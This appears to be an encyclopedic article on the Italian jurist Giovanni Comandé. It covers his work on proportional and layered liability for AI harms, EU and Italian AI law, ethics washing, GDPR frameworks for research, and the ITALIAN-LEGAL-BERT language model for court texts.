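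In 2013 he and Luca Nocco connected this principle with compensation in *Proportional Liability as an Application of the Precautionary Principle*. Courts usually treat causation as all or nothing. In Italy the claimant in a civil case must show that the defendant more likely than not caused the harm, and then recovers the whole loss. Under proportional liability, the defendant pays a share of the loss equal to the probability of having caused it.

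Suppose a company's product is 40% likely to have caused each of 100 similar injuries, and each injury costs €100,000. The company probably caused about 40 of them, or €4 million of harm, but under the usual rule it pays nothing. If the probability rises to 60%, it pays €10 million for all 100 injuries, although it probably caused only €6 million of harm. Under proportional liability, it would pay €4 million in the first case and €6 million in the second, which gives it a better incentive to take precautions even though the cause of each injury remains uncertain.

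The drawback is that no individual victim receives the right amount. If each is paid 40% of their loss, the people whom the product injured get too little, while the others get money from a company that did not hurt them. Italian judges have wavered too. In 2009 the Court of Cassation let judges reduce damages where a patient's existing condition might have contributed to the harm, but in 2011 it refused to divide causation itself into percentages.

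The European Group on Tort Law, of which Comandé is a member, accepted a limited version of proportional liability in its 2005 principles. Where several activities could each have caused the whole damage and nobody knows which one did, each counts as a cause in proportion to the likelihood that it caused the damage. This rule suits cases involving AI systems with many suppliers better than cases where a patient's illness may have had natural causes.

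### A robot injures a pedestrian

In 2011, Comandé published an article in *Advanced Robotics* on how Italian law regulates robots in urban areas. Around that time, engineers at Sant'Anna were testing DustCart, a wheeled robot that collected household rubbish, in the Tuscan town of Peccioli. Suppose a similar robot fails to detect a woman carrying an umbrella, knocks her down and breaks her hip, causing her a loss of €100,000. One company built the robot, another supplies its navigation software and updated it the night before the accident, and a waste contractor runs it on a route approved by the city.

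A layered scheme might give each of them duties before the accident. The following examples are illustrative, not Comandé's own. The manufacturer would have to test the robot in foreseeable weather and build in a recorder. The software company would have to test every update before release. The contractor would have to supervise the robot and take it off the street when conditions exceeded its limits. The city would have to check whether the pavement was wide enough before approving the route.

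After the accident, the woman's lawyer asks for the records. They might show that the update made the robot slower to classify a shape as a person, that nobody tested it in rain, and that the contractor ignored a weather warning. Because of the duties to test and record, she would then have evidence of fault against two companies, rather than knowing only that a robot hit her.

But the records may not settle the matter. Say an expert puts the probability that the manufacturer's sensor caused the injury at 45%, the software at 35% and the contractor at 20%. No company is more likely than not to have caused the injury, so if the woman must prove her case against each separately, she may recover nothing. Under proportional liability, the three companies would owe her €45,000, €35,000 and €20,000. If the software company is bankrupt, though, she is left with €65,000.

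Joint liability would protect her better. She could claim the full €100,000 from any one of the companies, which would then have to recover the others' shares and bear the loss if one of them could not pay. Spreading duties over many parties therefore helps victims only if they can still claim full compensation from one of them. The layers can determine how the companies divide the cost among themselves.

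When a contractor's robot injures someone, Italian law may already give that person a claim against the contractor. Under Article 2051 of the Civil Code, whoever has custody of a thing pays for the harm it causes unless they prove that an event beyond their control caused the harm. The contractor would struggle to show that a fault in its own robot was such an event. So for physical accidents with an identifiable operator, the gap in liability may be smaller than the literature on AI suggests.

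### Other answers from the 2019 volume

Comandé presented his theory alongside several rival theories. Lohsse and colleagues support strict liability for operators or users in addition to manufacturers' liability, because many risks depend on how people use AI and cannot be traced to a defect. In the robot case, the contractor would pay. The European Parliament took up this idea in 2020 and recommended strict liability, with compulsory insurance, for operators of high-risk AI. Its proposal would have capped compensation for death or injury at €2 million.

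The German scholar Gerhard Wagner focuses on the manufacturer as the "best cost avoider", the party that can prevent accidents most cheaply. A contractor can keep a robot indoors when it rains but cannot rewrite its software. Wagner also considers unbundling, where customers buy hardware and software from different companies. Unbundling weakens the case for holding the hardware manufacturer liable for everything, and is easier to handle with a layered approach.

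Georg Borges examines compulsory insurance and compensation funds. Insurance protects the injured person if the liable party is bankrupt, and insurers can charge safe operators lower premiums once they have enough data on accidents. Vasudevan (2023), in *Addressing the Liability Gap in AI Accidents*, recommends strict liability with no-fault insurance for high-risk systems, but warns that insurance may change how policyholders behave.

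A fund can compensate victims even when nobody can identify the responsible company. *AI, Consumers and Tort Law* (2024) suggests an EU-wide fund financed by industry and insurers. Erdélyi and Erdélyi also favour a fund in *The AI Liability Puzzle and a Fund-Based Work-Around* (2021). If a fund replaced liability and charged every company the same, careful companies would subsidise careless ones. A fund works better for cases that liability and insurance don't cover.

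All of this is compatible with Comandé's theory. Lohsse and colleagues themselves conclude that no traditional concept will be enough on its own, and call for a "multi-layered sector-specific approach" that readjusts and combines existing ones. Comandé's version differs in the role it gives to accountability. For an injured pedestrian, strict operator liability backed by insurance is simpler and faster. Layers of accountability are more useful for dividing the cost afterwards, and for harms where the victim cannot identify an operator.

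### Compliance as a shield

If liability is tied to duties of accountability, a company could escape it by proving that it did everything the rules required, leaving victims to bear the cost of every accident the rules failed to prevent. Article 2050 allows such a defence in principle, though Italian courts have interpreted "all suitable measures" strictly. A rule that accepted a certificate or a completed checklist as proof would be far more generous to companies.

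*Liability and Standard of Care in AI-Driven Psychiatric Practice* describes a "reliance model" in which the law partly shields clinicians from liability when they reasonably rely on certified AI systems. This protection may encourage clinicians to trust the AI too readily and neglect their own understanding of the patient.

In the EU, a manufacturer's product is presumed to comply with safety law if it follows certain official technical standards. Cristina Amato's chapter in the 2019 volume discusses how this presumption should affect proof of a defect. Standards committees write for foreseeable risks, and industry usually has more seats on them than consumers do. Treating compliance as proof of safety would therefore be worst for people harmed by behaviour the committees did not foresee.

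Accountability can, however, help victims without shielding companies from liability. A court can treat a missing test or a deleted log as evidence against the company, while still requiring a fully compliant manufacturer to pay if its product is defective. Compliance would then matter mostly when companies dispute how to split the compensation between them. Businesses would have a reason to invest in compliance, because it would reduce both accidents and their share of the compensation. They might also be tempted to record less, so courts must be able to draw conclusions from missing records.

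### The law since 2019

The EU has since adopted much of this approach for products. Its new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, while the 1985 rules still govern older ones. It covers software, including AI, but not free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Courts must consider the effect of a product's ability to learn when judging whether it is defective. Manufacturers also remain liable for defects that arise after the sale from updates they control, or from their failure to supply updates needed for safety.

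Proof becomes easier too. If the injured woman makes a plausible claim, the court can order the company to disclose evidence. The court must presume a defect if the company refuses, if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. When the technology makes proof excessively difficult, she only needs to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The company can rebut these presumptions.

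Under the directive, companies that are liable for the same damage are jointly liable, so an injured person can claim the whole amount from any one of them. Compliance with the law is a defence only when the legal requirement itself caused the defect. The directive therefore largely avoids both weaknesses of a layered system, in which victims may have to divide their claims among companies and companies may use compliance to escape liability. It keeps the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time, although member states may limit it. That defence could matter a great deal for AI systems that behave in unforeseen ways.

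Most of the duties that apply before harm occurs come from the AI Act. It bans some practices, sets extensive requirements for high-risk systems, requires transparency for some others, such as chatbots, and leaves most AI alone. General-purpose models, which can serve many tasks, have separate rules. Providers of high-risk systems must manage foreseeable risks, document their work and monitor the system after sale. Organisations that use these systems must follow the instructions, supervise them and keep their logs. These duties resemble a set of layers, each applying to a different party.

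However, the new liability rules start in December 2026, before the AI Act's high-risk duties that should support them. Under the Digital Omnibus, those duties start in December 2027 for listed uses and in August 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws regulate. For a year or more, victims will be able to use breaches of other safety rules to establish a defect, but mostly not breaches of the high-risk duties.

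The EU gave up a second part of its plan, the AI Liability Directive, which the Commission had proposed in 2022. As Future of Life Institute (2023) explains, the directive would have covered fault-based claims for harm from any AI system, whatever its risk class. Courts could have ordered disclosure about high-risk systems. If a victim proved a breach of duty and showed that the AI's output caused the damage, the court could also have presumed that the breach had influenced the output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement.

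The withdrawal matters most for the people in Comandé's work on classification. Wendehorst (2022), in *Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the law must address risks to fundamental rights as well as safety. The new Product Liability Directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage and loss of private data, but not a false label or a discriminatory refusal of credit. The driver whom advertisers mistake for a sex addict would have to claim under the GDPR, which covers distress as well as financial loss, and prove that a breach of the regulation caused his harm. The abandoned directive would not have given him a new right to damages, but it could have helped him prove his claim.

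Italy must put the new product liability directive into national law by December 9, 2026. Its current rules, in the Consumer Code, follow the 1985 directive. If Italy misses the deadline, a victim cannot enforce the new directive directly against a private company, though judges must interpret Italian law in line with it as far as possible.

Italy's AI law, no. 132 of September 2025, may go further than the EU. It instructs the government to protect injured people in civil liability cases, including through rules on who must prove what, and to take account of the AI Act's risk classes and duties. Such rules could let a person harmed by a high-risk system rely on the fact that the provider's records are missing in an ordinary fault claim, the kind of claim where the directive's withdrawal left the largest gap.

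## Putting legal rules into data science and court analytics

Duties to prevent harm have little effect if the people who build a system learn about them too late. Compliance by design means building legal requirements into a system or research process from the start. Comandé has worked on this approach in European research projects on data science. In 2017 he called for ethical principles in algorithms, but by 2020 he was warning about ethics without law.

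### Ethics washing

In 2019 an expert group appointed by the European Commission published ethics guidelines for "trustworthy AI", which it defined as lawful, ethical and robust. It covered the ethical and technical aspects in detail but largely left the law to other texts.

Comandé published *Unfolding the Legal Component of Trustworthy AI: A Must to Avoid Ethics Washing* in an Italian comparative law yearbook in 2020. He argues that stating ethical principles without spelling out the legal duties behind them encourages ethics washing, the use of ethics talk to look responsible and avoid binding rules. For example, a company can announce that it values fairness without saying what it owes a customer it treats unfairly, even though a court may order it to compensate her under discrimination law.

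Most of this law predates the AI Act. It includes the EU treaties and Charter of Fundamental Rights, the GDPR, and the rules on discrimination, consumer protection and defective products. Comandé's Sant'Anna colleague Denise Amram took a similar view in *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and the Council* (2021), her comments on the draft AI Act. She asked for practical tools to link ethics with law and described a framework with several levels: the GDPR, a possible general regulation on AI, safeguards in national and sector-specific law, and non-binding guidance.

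Moraes (2026), in *From Ethics to effective Legal Protection*, explains in more detail why ethics is not enough. Ethical values correspond only loosely to legal rights, and ethical theories conflict. A utilitarian, for instance, might accept a bias against a minority if the total benefit is large enough. Ethics also has no means of enforcement, no final authority and no set procedure for cases where privacy and fairness clash, whereas courts provide all three. But Moraes warns against automating the law completely, because people must still be able to contest the result. A cookie banner can help a website obtain valid consent, but it can also trick people into clicking "accept", so regulators still have to check it.

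The case for guidelines is that legislation is slow. Access Now's *Algorithmic accountability* notes that the expert group assumed ethics was best placed to fill the gap when law lags behind technology. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the group, spoke of ethics washing in a 2019 article excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*. He said he was not proud of the compromise but still called the guidelines the best in the world. He had wanted "red lines", including one against scoring citizens, but the final text listed such uses only as concerns.

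The AI Act has since banned social scoring, and its preamble refers to the group's principles. So the guidelines don't seem to have held back legislation, contrary to what the charge of ethics washing would suggest. But scoring became illegal only when legislators banned it, which supports Comandé's main point.

### Checking a dataset in SoBigData

SoBigData is a European infrastructure that gives researchers shared datasets and tools for studying social life, including people's movements and social media posts. It started in 2015, and its second phase, SoBigData++, ran from 2020 to 2024 with a budget of almost €10 million. According to *Ethics and Legality Framework activities 1* (Durán, 2021), Comandé's team led the task on "bottom-up" ethics and legality. The team held panels for researchers on subjects such as mobility data and intellectual property, and spent three months auditing the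 infrastructure's online datasets.

Other members of the project wrote its legal framework. *An ethico-legal framework for social data science* (Forgó, Hänold and colleagues, 2020) sets out what the GDPR requires of a researcher. Suppose she wants to study traffic jams with the GPS tracks of 10,000 cars. She should find out where the tracks came from and whether anyone holds intellectual property rights in them. Then she has to decide whether they are personal data. Removing the drivers' names is not enough, because their routes can still single them out. Even if the data are anonymous now, she must check again later, because re-identification gets easier over time.

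If the data are personal, she needs a specific purpose and a legal ground. The drivers' consent can be that ground, but often nobody asked for it. She may then be able to rely on a legitimate interest that outweighs theirs or, for sensitive data such as visits to a clinic, on a research exemption in national law. She may use only the data she needs, which for traffic jams might be the number of cars on each road per hour instead of whole journeys. She must also inform the drivers or, if contacting them is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, protect them in other ways, such as publishing what she would have told them.

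Where the research requires it, she also applies to her own university's ethics committee. If necessary, she seeks advance approval from the project's Board for Operational Ethics and Legality, according to SoBigData++'s grant agreement with the Commission (2020).

By mid-2021 the board had received 13 requests and had taken 30 days on average to answer. It responded positively to all but four, which needed a formal opinion from an official ethics committee. Durán (2024), in *Ethics and Legality Framework activities 3*, reports that many later applicants had overlooked the origin of their data, intellectual property or the lack of consent. The project therefore changed its forms to ask more about datasets. The reviewers had the impression that researchers then paid more attention to the law, but they did not measure this.

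A board like this could be a form of ethics washing. In *How Can We Know if You are Serious?*, Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade (2025) are concerned with "symbolic" ethics offices in organisations that develop AI. SoBigData's board had little power of its own, but it referred difficult cases to committees with formal authority, and the changed forms made it harder for applicants to skip the legal questions.

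### A research-friendly GDPR

In *It's Time* (2022), Comandé and Giulia Schneider propose using the GDPR, which many researchers see as an obstacle, to make the EU's "data spaces" friendlier to research. Data spaces are shared pools of data the EU is setting up for sectors such as health and transport.

The GDPR generally treats research as compatible with the original purpose of collecting the data, so researchers can reuse a hospital's treatment records in a study if they have a legal ground. They may also keep data for longer and can sometimes refuse a request to delete them. In return, they must protect the people concerned, for example by replacing names with codes. Lawyers who read these provisions as exceptions will interpret them narrowly, while reading them as a special regime that balances two public interests gives researchers more freedom.

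The main objection to a generous reading of the GDPR is that companies do research too. The EDPS (2020), the EU's data protection supervisor, warned that it is increasingly hard to distinguish research that benefits society from research that mainly serves private interests. An advertising company that studies which drivers respond to which adverts could call this research. A generous reading might therefore help the companies that Comandé criticised in his work on the classifying society.

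The EDPS also described corporate secrecy as a major barrier to social science. The GDPR's research rules don't remove this barrier, because they allow companies to share data but don't require them to.

The European Health Data Space, a regulation in force since March 2025, deals with both problems for health data. Data holders will have to make data available, and a public body will decide who may use them and for what. The regulation forbids using the data for advertising or for decisions that harm the people concerned, such as raising their insurance premiums. These rules, most of which apply from 2029, seem a better safeguard than the definition of "research" alone. The Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the GDPR would define scientific research but allow it to serve a commercial interest too.

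### Training lawyers and data scientists together

Compliance by design needs people who understand both law and data science. Comandé coordinated LeADS ("Legality Attentive Data Scientists"), an EU doctoral programme that ran from 2021 to 2024 with a budget of €3.8 million. According to the Sant'Anna School of Advanced Studies, it aimed to train 15 researchers as experts in both fields and to produce a common language for them. The Brussels university VUB describes a curriculum of six interdisciplinary modules, joint mentoring and discussion games.

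The programme aimed to change law as well as data science. ISTI-CNR's *LeADS Legality Attentive Data Scientists* gives the example of preventing legal rules that are technologically impossible to follow. It can be very hard, for instance, to delete one person's data from a trained model, and a legislator should know that before requiring it.

The EU's CORDIS page on the programme's results, *Legality Attentive Data Scientists*, lists a final book, a board game and a 2024 special issue with papers by the doctoral researchers. The 2022 publications listed on CORDIS are mostly conference papers, on subjects including consent and data protection. These publications show that the researchers worked across law and data science, but not whether companies and regulators now build better systems as a result.

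Comandé also edited the *Elgar Encyclopedia of Law and Data Science* (2022), which has more than forty entries by lawyers, computer scientists and data analysts. It explains the concepts that these groups share or use differently, including algorithmic fairness and consent. A computer scientist may call a credit model fair if it rejects equal shares of the men and women who would have repaid, while a lawyer asks whether the lender discriminated, directly or indirectly, against a particular woman. A model can pass the statistical test and still break the law. A programmer treats consent as a setting, but a lawyer also asks whether the person understood what they were agreeing to and was free to refuse.

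### ITALIAN-LEGAL-BERT

Comandé has also applied data science to the law. Sant'Anna's Predictive Jurisprudence project, which began in 2019, uses it on Italian court decisions. The project's best-known tool is ITALIAN-LEGAL-BERT, a language model that Comandé developed with the data scientist Daniele Licari.

BERT, a type of language model Google introduced in 2018, learns by guessing hidden words from the words on both sides. It represents each word as a list of numbers that depends on its context. Licari and Comandè (2022), in *ITALIAN-LEGAL-BERT*, started from a BERT model that others had trained on 81 gigabytes of general Italian text, such as Wikipedia. That model handled legal language poorly. For example, *nullità* and *annullabilità* both suggest "annulment" in everyday Italian but are different concepts in law.

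They therefore downloaded about 235,000 civil judgments, orders and decrees from a public archive of the Italian courts. After cleaning, these came to 21 million sentences and almost 500 million words. They trained the model on this text for four more rounds, using a single graphics processor. Then they compared it with the general model on several tasks.

| Test | General Italian BERT | ITALIAN-LEGAL-BERT |
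|---|---|---|
| Guessing hidden words in civil cases (perplexity, lower is better) | 10.99 | 8.99 |
| Guessing hidden words in criminal cases (perplexity, lower is better) | 6.05 | 5.05 |
| Finding people's names and roles (F1, higher is better) | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Assigning sentences to parts of a judgment (F1) | 0.869 | 0.890 |
| Recognising related passages (F1) | 0.789 | 0.822 |

A perplexity of 9 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among nine equally likely words. F1 combines the share of the right items that a model finds with the share of its answers that are right, and its maximum is 1.

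The legal model did better on every test, but usually only slightly. The scores for related passages are probably too high for both models, because Licari and Comandè chose the cut-off for "related" using the same passages they scored the models on. For the test on names, they used 118 judgments from the Court of Genoa, half on personal injury and half on family law. The legal model was much better at finding witnesses but worse at finding the parties' children.

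Sorting sentences is useful because Italian judgments don't follow a strict format. Licari and Comandè distinguished five parts: the introduction, the parties' requests, the history of the case, the reasons and the decision. A lawyer who wants to know how judges justify an award can then search only the reasons.

With a colleague, they had also built a tool to anonymise judgments. They used it to test whether the model relied on names, for instance by learning that a sentence containing a certain judge's name belongs to the decision. They replaced names and other details with "OMISSIS" or with a category such as "PERSON". The legal model's F1 stayed at 0.890 with "OMISSIS" and fell to 0.866 with categories, so it hardly relied on the names. This is reassuring for sorting sentences but is little evidence about bias in other tasks. Removing names doesn't fully anonymise a judgment, since neighbours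 may recognise an unusual accident.

In *ITALIAN-LEGAL-BERT models for improving natural language processing tasks*, Comandè and Licari (2024) presented four versions of the model and found that they outperformed general Italian BERT, by then an old benchmark, on several legal tasks. In *Adapting a Large Language Model to the Legal Domain*, Basile and de Gemmis (2024) trained Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, on Italian legislation. It completed legal sentences better than the original Llama, but they did not compare it with ITALIAN-LEGAL-BERT. Their version of Llama has 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, while the original ITALIAN-LEGAL-BERT has 110 million.

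Today's leading models are far more capable than either. They can read a whole judgment, summarise it and answer questions about it, whereas the original ITALIAN-LEGAL-BERT reads at most 512 word pieces at a time and needs labelled examples for each new task. Its remaining advantage is that a court can run it cheaply on its own computers without sending confidential files to a company.

### Search and prediction

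Despite the project's name, the tests in the 2022 paper concerned searching and sorting, not predicting who wins a case. Much related work has the same focus. In *Exploring domain and task adaptation of LamBERTa models for article retrieval*, for example, Simeri and Tagarelli used a legal language model to find relevant articles of the Italian Civil Code. If such a tool returns the wrong article, a lawyer can read it and notice, but she may still miss a relevant one that the tool left out.

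A prediction is harder to check. A model trained on past cases might give a claimant a 70% chance of winning, or estimate an award of €40,000. Such predictions could help people decide whether to sue and reveal that judges treat similar injuries differently. But the model learns from what judges did, including their mistakes and prejudices.

For example, Licari and Comandè hid the word "father" in the sentence "The father can see his son on alternate weekends". The general model gave "father" a probability of 28% and ranked "parent" higher, while the legal model gave "father" 99%. Licari and Comandè present this as a sign that the legal model understands the legal context. It also suggests that the model has learned that fathers are usually the ones who visit, although the masculine Italian article before the gap almost ruled out "mother". A tool that predicted custody decisions from the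 same judgments might discourage a father from asking for more time with his son.

Past judgments also become outdated. A model trained on Italian cases up to 2010 would have missed the Court of Cassation's 2011 change of position on patients with an existing illness. If people settle according to such predictions, judges will see fewer cases that could change the law, and later models will learn from the judgments that remain.

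This objection does not rule out all prediction. The tables that Italian judges use to set injury compensation also draw on past awards, but the tables are public, and a judge can depart from them and explain why. A predictive tool would be easier to defend if it showed the cases behind its estimate, their dates and how widely the awards varied.

### The rules on AI in courts

The AI Act treats AI as high-risk if courts use it to research and interpret facts and law or to apply the law to a case, or if it is used similarly in alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration. The Act's preamble says that AI may support judges but must not replace them. It excludes purely administrative tasks, such as anonymising judgments, from the high-risk category. A system that performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task can also be exempt from the high-risk rules. This exemption probably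 covers a tool that sorts sentences, but almost certainly not one that predicts outcomes for a judge. The duties for these high-risk systems apply from December 2027.

Italy's Law 132 of 2025, already in force, reserves to judges every decision on interpreting and applying the law, assessing facts and evidence, and adopting measures. The Ministry of Justice regulates the use of AI for organising the courts and for administrative work. Until the AI Act applies in full, the ordinary courts also need the ministry's authorisation to test or use AI. Lawyers may use AI only to support their work, in which their own intellectual effort must prevail, and must tell clients about any AI they use.

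An Italian judge may therefore consult a prediction from an authorised tool but must reach her own decision. As with automated credit decisions, outsiders cannot easily tell whether she did. Her written reasons help, since a party can appeal if they are missing or inadequate, but she can also write good reasons for a result the software suggested.

The rules on courts don't cover an insurer that uses predicted awards to decide how much to offer an injured person. She can refuse the offer and sue, but she may accept it if she needs the money quickly, and then no judge will review the prediction.
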